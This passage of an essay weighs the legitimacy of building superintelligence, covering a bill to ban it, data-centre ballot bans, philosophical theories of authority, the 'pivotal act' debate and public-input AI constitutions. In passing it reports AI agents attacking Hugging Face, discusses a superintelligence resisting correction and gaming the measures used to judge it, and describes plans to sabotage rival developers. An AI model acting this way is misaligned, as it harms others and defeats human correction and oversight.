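Public opinion can affect the project most directly through law. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Almost two weeks earlier, Common Dreams had reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) that more than two-thirds of voters supported the bill. Because they were asked before it was introduced, they were probably judging a short description of it.

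Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats have since won control. That makes a hearing more likely, but President Trump has resisted tighter oversight and could veto a ban. The bill would also be hard to apply. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and a developer could argue for years about whether a model that is better than people at mathematics but not at running a business meets that definition.

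Refusing permits for data centres has stopped more so far. On 3 November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans and four that banned sites using more than 25 megawatts. Even Safe Superintelligence, a small developer, may need ten times that much power by 2028, according to FutureSearch's central forecast.

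But a developer refused in one town can usually build in another, and Mamo said that parts of the country still want the investment. Ohio alone has more than 200 data centres. Local bans are therefore more likely to delay a project and raise its costs than to stop it. Statewide bans could change that, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Local bans also affect careful and reckless developers alike, because both need the same amount of electricity.

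Lawsuits work better after something has gone wrong. California could sue OpenAI in November because the company's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the webinar that existing liability law could address some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and courts will rarely stop a company from building something just because most people dislike it.

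Public disapproval can affect the laboratories through recruitment. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Because these employees still worked for the developers, their endorsements are better evidence of dissent than of a staff shortage.

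In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen resigned. Google gave in, letting the contract lapse and promising not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025. Google had other work for its engineers at the time of the protest and lost little by dropping one contract, but a company built around superintelligence would have to give up its main purpose to meet a similar demand.

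Investors have so far been the weakest channel for public disapproval. CBS News reported a steep fall in the stock market as Americans rejected data centres, but share prices fall for many reasons. Anthropic also found buyers for its shares less than three weeks after the election. Investors will probably react to disapproval only when it threatens profits, as a long series of refused permits might. Anthropic, for example, cannot grow at the rate on which its compute contracts are based if its suppliers have nowhere to install the chips.

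### The experiment that Harvard cancelled

No public protest has yet ended a leading AI project, but protest helped end a well-funded research project at Harvard. The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a plan to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon some 20 kilometres up and measure how the particles behaved. The researchers wanted to know whether a much larger release could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Private donors, including Bill Gates, supported Harvard's wider research programme on the subject.

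In 2021 the team planned a flight from northern Sweden to test its equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for its cancellation. They objected to the technology it was meant to lead to and to not being consulted, but did not claim that the flight itself would hurt anyone. That March, Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to the Swedish public, and the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew. Harvard announced in March 2024 that the experiment was over.

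Opponents of superintelligence make a similar argument. They too worry less about the next training run than about where it leads, so proof that one step is safe may not satisfy them. SCoPEx also shows that opponents can stop a project without a majority if it depends on a partner with little reason to take the risk. The Swedish Space Corporation had other customers and could easily do without SCoPEx.

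Leading AI developers are much harder to stop in this way. SCoPEx earned nothing and few people would have missed it, whereas more than a billion people use AI, investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and governments want it for their armed forces. A developer also doesn't need permission from a launch operator or a university committee to train a model. Public objection would probably have a better chance of stopping a joint laboratory than of stopping OpenAI or Google, because the laboratory would need a host country and the continuing consent of its members.

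If the public turns against superintelligence without getting a law that binds everyone, the careful projects may be the first to stop. Solar geoengineering may be a precedent. While Harvard's team was waiting for approval, a start-up called Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government. In October 2025 another company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop sunlight-reflecting particles commercially. Harvard's researchers had set up an advisory committee and promised to listen to it, which gave their opponents a way to put pressure on the project. Careful AI projects also give outsiders ways to object, through trusts, published safety rules and independent evaluators.

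## Who has the right to decide that it should be built?

A project is legitimate if it has the right to go ahead, whether or not the public approves. A court may rightly acquit someone whom most people believe guilty, and a popular company may have no right to do what it does. Legitimacy affects a project's survival because people more readily tolerate decisions they dislike when they accept that somebody was entitled to make them. People are also likely to ask who authorized a project that claims to act for all of humanity.

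### Consent, procedure and results

Philosophers have mostly tried to base the right to exercise power on the consent of the people affected, a fair procedure, or good results. Rost (2026) surveys the main versions in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

Nobody can get the actual consent of eight billion people, so theories of consent often use a weaker standard. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition similarly relied on what people would want rather than what they had agreed to. In theories of procedure, legitimacy depends on how people reached a decision. Jürgen Habermas argued that legitimate law comes out of discussion among free and equal citizens.

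According to theories based on results, an authority is legitimate if people do better by obeying it. Joseph Raz thought an authority legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. David Estlund objects that knowing best does not give anyone authority over others, just as a doctor who is correct about your diet still has no right to lock your fridge.

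| | Consent | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Staff, investors and customers choose to deal with it; nobody else does | Its directors decide, and outsiders can only sue or lobby | It may bring cures and wealth, but it judges its own success |
| A state | In a democracy, citizens can vote the government out; foreigners cannot | A law passed after open debate would be fair to citizens; a secret programme would not | It can put safety above profit, but may put its own power above both |
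| A group of states | More people have a representative, though nobody elected some of the governments | Each member has a say, often a larger one if it pays more | Members can check each other, but may act too slowly |

A company's best argument is that it needs nobody's permission, because people in a free country may build what the law does not forbid. Nobody voted on the internet, for example. But that freedom has never covered putting strangers in serious danger. Congress could give a company some of the state's authority by passing a law that allowed superintelligence under set conditions. That authority would still come from Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. Belfield ranked an allied project highest for legitimacy partly for this reason, though most of the world would have no vote in an alliance of rich democracies either.

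### Risk without consent

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the companies building superintelligence have no right to continue. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026), Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. Torres argues that the police would arrest its chief executive, yet AI executives warn of worse from their own work and carry on. Torres quotes Musk as putting the chance that everyone dies at 20 per cent and Amodei at 25 per cent, though Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

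Torres also recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never created one. Torres calls this a lie, but Altman may have meant it and OpenAI may have dropped the plan later. The remark is better evidence that Altman once accepted the objection.

If Torres meant that nobody may endanger another person without that person's agreement, the principle would forbid driving, which puts pedestrians at risk, and flying, which puts people on the ground at risk. Most people accept these risks because the danger is small, nearly everyone benefits from transport, and voters can change the rules. Regulators also set limits. Since 1986, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to keep the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident, for someone living near a reactor, below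 a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents.

Superintelligence does badly by each of these standards. The closest precedent is the first atomic test. Physicists considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly said later that they would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Musk's estimate is more than 60,000 times higher. It is only a guess, but someone who makes that guess and continues needs a much better justification than a driver does.

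Torres's charge holds if it is a demand for collective consent, which is what most of the essay calls for. Torres's prediction that voters would end the whole enterprise is less convincing, since likely voters in one June survey preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by three to one.

The best answer to Torres is that delay also harms people who did not consent to it. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would immediately prevent half of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a year's delay would mean 31 million more deaths. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. On these figures, a year's delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, which would easily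 exceed that threshold. But a delay would not save lives overall if it only let a careless rival take the lead.

The number of lives at stake does not determine who has the right to decide whether to build a superintelligence. A dying patient can accept a dangerous experimental drug for herself, but she can't give it to her neighbours without asking them. A society can also end a delay that turns out to be a mistake.

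### Would a friendly superintelligence leave people free?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects to superintelligence even if nothing goes wrong. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", answering the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets.

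He relies on republicanism, a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit developed. Pettit holds that to be free, you must not be dominated by anyone. On a more familiar view, it is enough that nobody stops you from doing what you want. One party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Citizens of a good republic can obey its laws and remain free, because they can contest those laws and, if all else fails, overthrow the government.

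Even if a superintelligence asked people what they wanted and did exactly that, they would be unable to stop it from doing something else later, so they would keep their freedom only as long as it let them. Sparrow expects people in that position to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

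One reply is to build in limits so that the AI can't turn on anybody. Sparrow says that people would still be dominated by an AI that merely never wants to harm them, because it still could. Its design would have to make the desire impossible. He doubts that such a machine would count as an agent or that people could impose the limits on a superintelligence, and he worries about making its motives permanent when its idea of human interests might be wrong. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the first doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. The practical doubts remain, and somebody must also choose the limits. If a company could rewrite them, people would be at the company's mercy instead.

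Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God does not exist. This is a problem for people who would welcome such a God, but others can accept the conclusion. Luck's God is also good by definition, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on engineers working against a deadline.

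A stronger reply is to make the AI's authority revocable. Following Pettit, *Digital Domination* (2025) describes republican freedom as a kind of "antipower" that gives people reciprocal power over whoever governs them. People would have this power if they could reliably switch off or replace the AI. That would answer Sparrow's argument, but it would also contradict his assumption that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Altman and Brockman's proposal to cap how far AI may surpass people would help, because people have a better chance of overruling an AI only somewhat more capable than they are.

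It also matters what people would be giving up. Billions already live under governments they can't remove, and a few leaders with nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people without asking anyone. A friendly superintelligence might free someone from a violent husband or a secret police force, and that person could be much better off under one kind master than under several cruel ones. But the change might be permanent. Dictators die, and their subjects sometimes overthrow them, but a superintelligence might never die or lose power. Sparrow allows that people might have reason to agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. He therefore identifies a serious drawback of success without showing that it always outweighs the benefits.

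### When people cannot follow the ruler's reasons

Sparrow assumes that people would at least recognise bad treatment. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, asks what happens if they can't. In a 2026 paper, Rost argues that theories of government all take for granted "cognitive comparability", the idea that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways.

To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a narrow public job, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. A constitution limits its powers, human institutions can suspend it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. It also tries to do its job honestly. Rost then asks whether it meets six demands that people make of bodies such as central banks.

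| Demand | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligence | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Algorithms used in criminal sentencing | Citizens cannot judge reasons they cannot follow | Needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot assess its explanations or performance | May yield to technical progress |
| Correction | Roman dictators | It accepts correction only if it chooses to or cannot resist | May yield to technical progress, but disputed |
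| Non-domination | The European Commission | The gap in ability itself gives it uncontrolled power | Needs new theory |
| Limited scope | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It does everything better, so people keep giving it more to do | Better institutions may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation since 2008 | If it fails, everything that depends on it fails | Better institutions may help |

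The verdict on legitimacy depends on whether a system is opaque or incomprehensible. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept its workings secret. COMPAS was opaque, but anyone shown the formula could have understood it. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Better tools for looking inside AI would solve the problem of opacity but not that of incomprehensibility.

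The safeguards would also fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who employ economists, can see whether prices are rising, and can replace the bank's leaders. If legislators understood neither a superintelligence's reasons nor its effects, they could not question it properly and would not know when to replace it.

Raz's test offers a possible solution, since people can trust an adviser with a good record without following every argument. Rost thinks this may work when the AI is moderately more capable than people. If the gap is large, the AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could learn to influence the measures people use to judge it.

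People can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Levent Alpöge produced in November 2026 without reading every line, because a computer can check each step. No such checker exists for a decision about whom to tax or when to go to war. A superintelligence might explain itself very well in simple terms, but people would still have to trust that the explanation gave its real reasons.

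Rost considers the objection that a machine defined as superhuman is bound to fail tests built for humans, and replies that the tests are not rigged, because existing institutions get mixed results on them. This only partly answers the objection, since none of those institutions is superhuman. But anyone who rejects the tests must propose a replacement, and good results are a hard standard to apply when only the machine can judge them.

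### The plan to stop everyone else

A project's leaders might decide that they can't wait for permission. They could reason that a safe AI is no use if a rival builds an unsafe one a year later, so whoever succeeds first should use their AI to stop the others. People in the field call this a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky's usual example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI. He argued that nothing much weaker would work, because any system powerful enough to stop every rival would also be dangerous.

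Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that a rival's AI could cause extinction, but argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff leave and talk, so other developers learn that the project means to sabotage them. They become frightened and take more risks to finish first. In terms of the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the plan increases enmity, which makes every team less careful. The plan also attracts employees who are willing to break into other people's computers for the greater good, and their managers would have reason to fear them. If the project succeeded, it would be under pressure to act quickly, before rivals could defend themselves.

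Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but doesn't think AI developers should be the ones preparing to do it. Developers could instead show influential outsiders what their systems can do, and those outsiders could then support regulation.

Several readers replied that people who favour a pivotal act have usually given up on persuading governments. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggested that many states and companies could each build part of a shared defence, such as devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused.

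Those questions are fair, and they apply to MIRI's proposed treaty too, since somebody would have to deal with a country that broke it. But the treaty has a stronger claim to legitimacy, because the states that sign it agree to its enforcement and can help decide how it works, while a company that destroys its rivals' chips acts without anyone's consent. The pessimists' case has also weakened since 2022. MIRI itself found policymakers more receptive than it expected, and several leading developers now say they support shared limits. If governments still failed to act and a catastrophe were imminent, a pivotal act might be justified as an emergency measure. But the project itself would be judging whether there was an emergency, whether its AI was safe and whether it was fit to act, probably in secret.

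### Asking the public what an AI should value

Developers have tried a more modest way to share power, by asking people how an AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. In Anthropic's usual method, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a constitution, a written list of principles that the company's staff had drawn up. This time about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative of the country, proposed and voted on principles on Polis, an online platform. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

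The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across different groups of voters, and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and users found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions, including age, race and disability.

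In August 2025 OpenAI reported a related exercise in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to contested questions. The company compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI then changed some rules and declined to change others.

These experiments suggest that ordinary people can write workable rules for a chatbot, but they don't show that this makes the rules legitimate. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that constitutional AI is a technique for putting values into a model. It works equally well whether philosophers or voters choose the values, so using it does not make a developer democratic.

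One argument for public input starts from disagreement about values. If everyone knew the right values, a developer could justify its choices by showing that they were correct. Nobody can do this, so a fair vote might justify them instead.

One argument for voting is that crowds are often right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose correctly, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But if each has only a 49 per cent chance, those figures fall to 26 and 2 per cent. Real voters also influence each other, so their judgements aren't independent, and a panel of experts could cite the same theorem to justify deciding by themselves. A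 deeper problem, which Steingrüber and Baum notice, is that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, while the case for voting began with doubt about whether there is one.

Steingrüber and Baum find it more promising to argue that public input prevents a few people from coercing everyone else through an AI's values. Even this argument works only if an AI's values can coerce its users, if that coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, and if a vote would fix the problem when expert judgement could not. The first condition is doubtful for a chatbot that people can stop using, but would easily be met by a superintelligence that nobody could escape. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against an AI monopoly.

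A thousand Americans can give Anthropic good reasons to change how Claude answers questions, but they can't authorise the company to build superintelligence. Nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build it, and they had no power to speak for other Americans, let alone for people in Nigeria or Indonesia. Anthropic also chose the question they were asked and could ignore their answer.

Public input carries more authority when it leads to a binding decision. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens, chosen at random to reflect the population, recommended loosening the country's constitutional ban on abortion. The recommendation was not binding, but parliament studied it and called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change. A country could decide about superintelligence in the same way, starting with whether anyone should build it. Its citizens would then have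 authorised the risk to themselves, but people in other countries would face the same risk without a vote.
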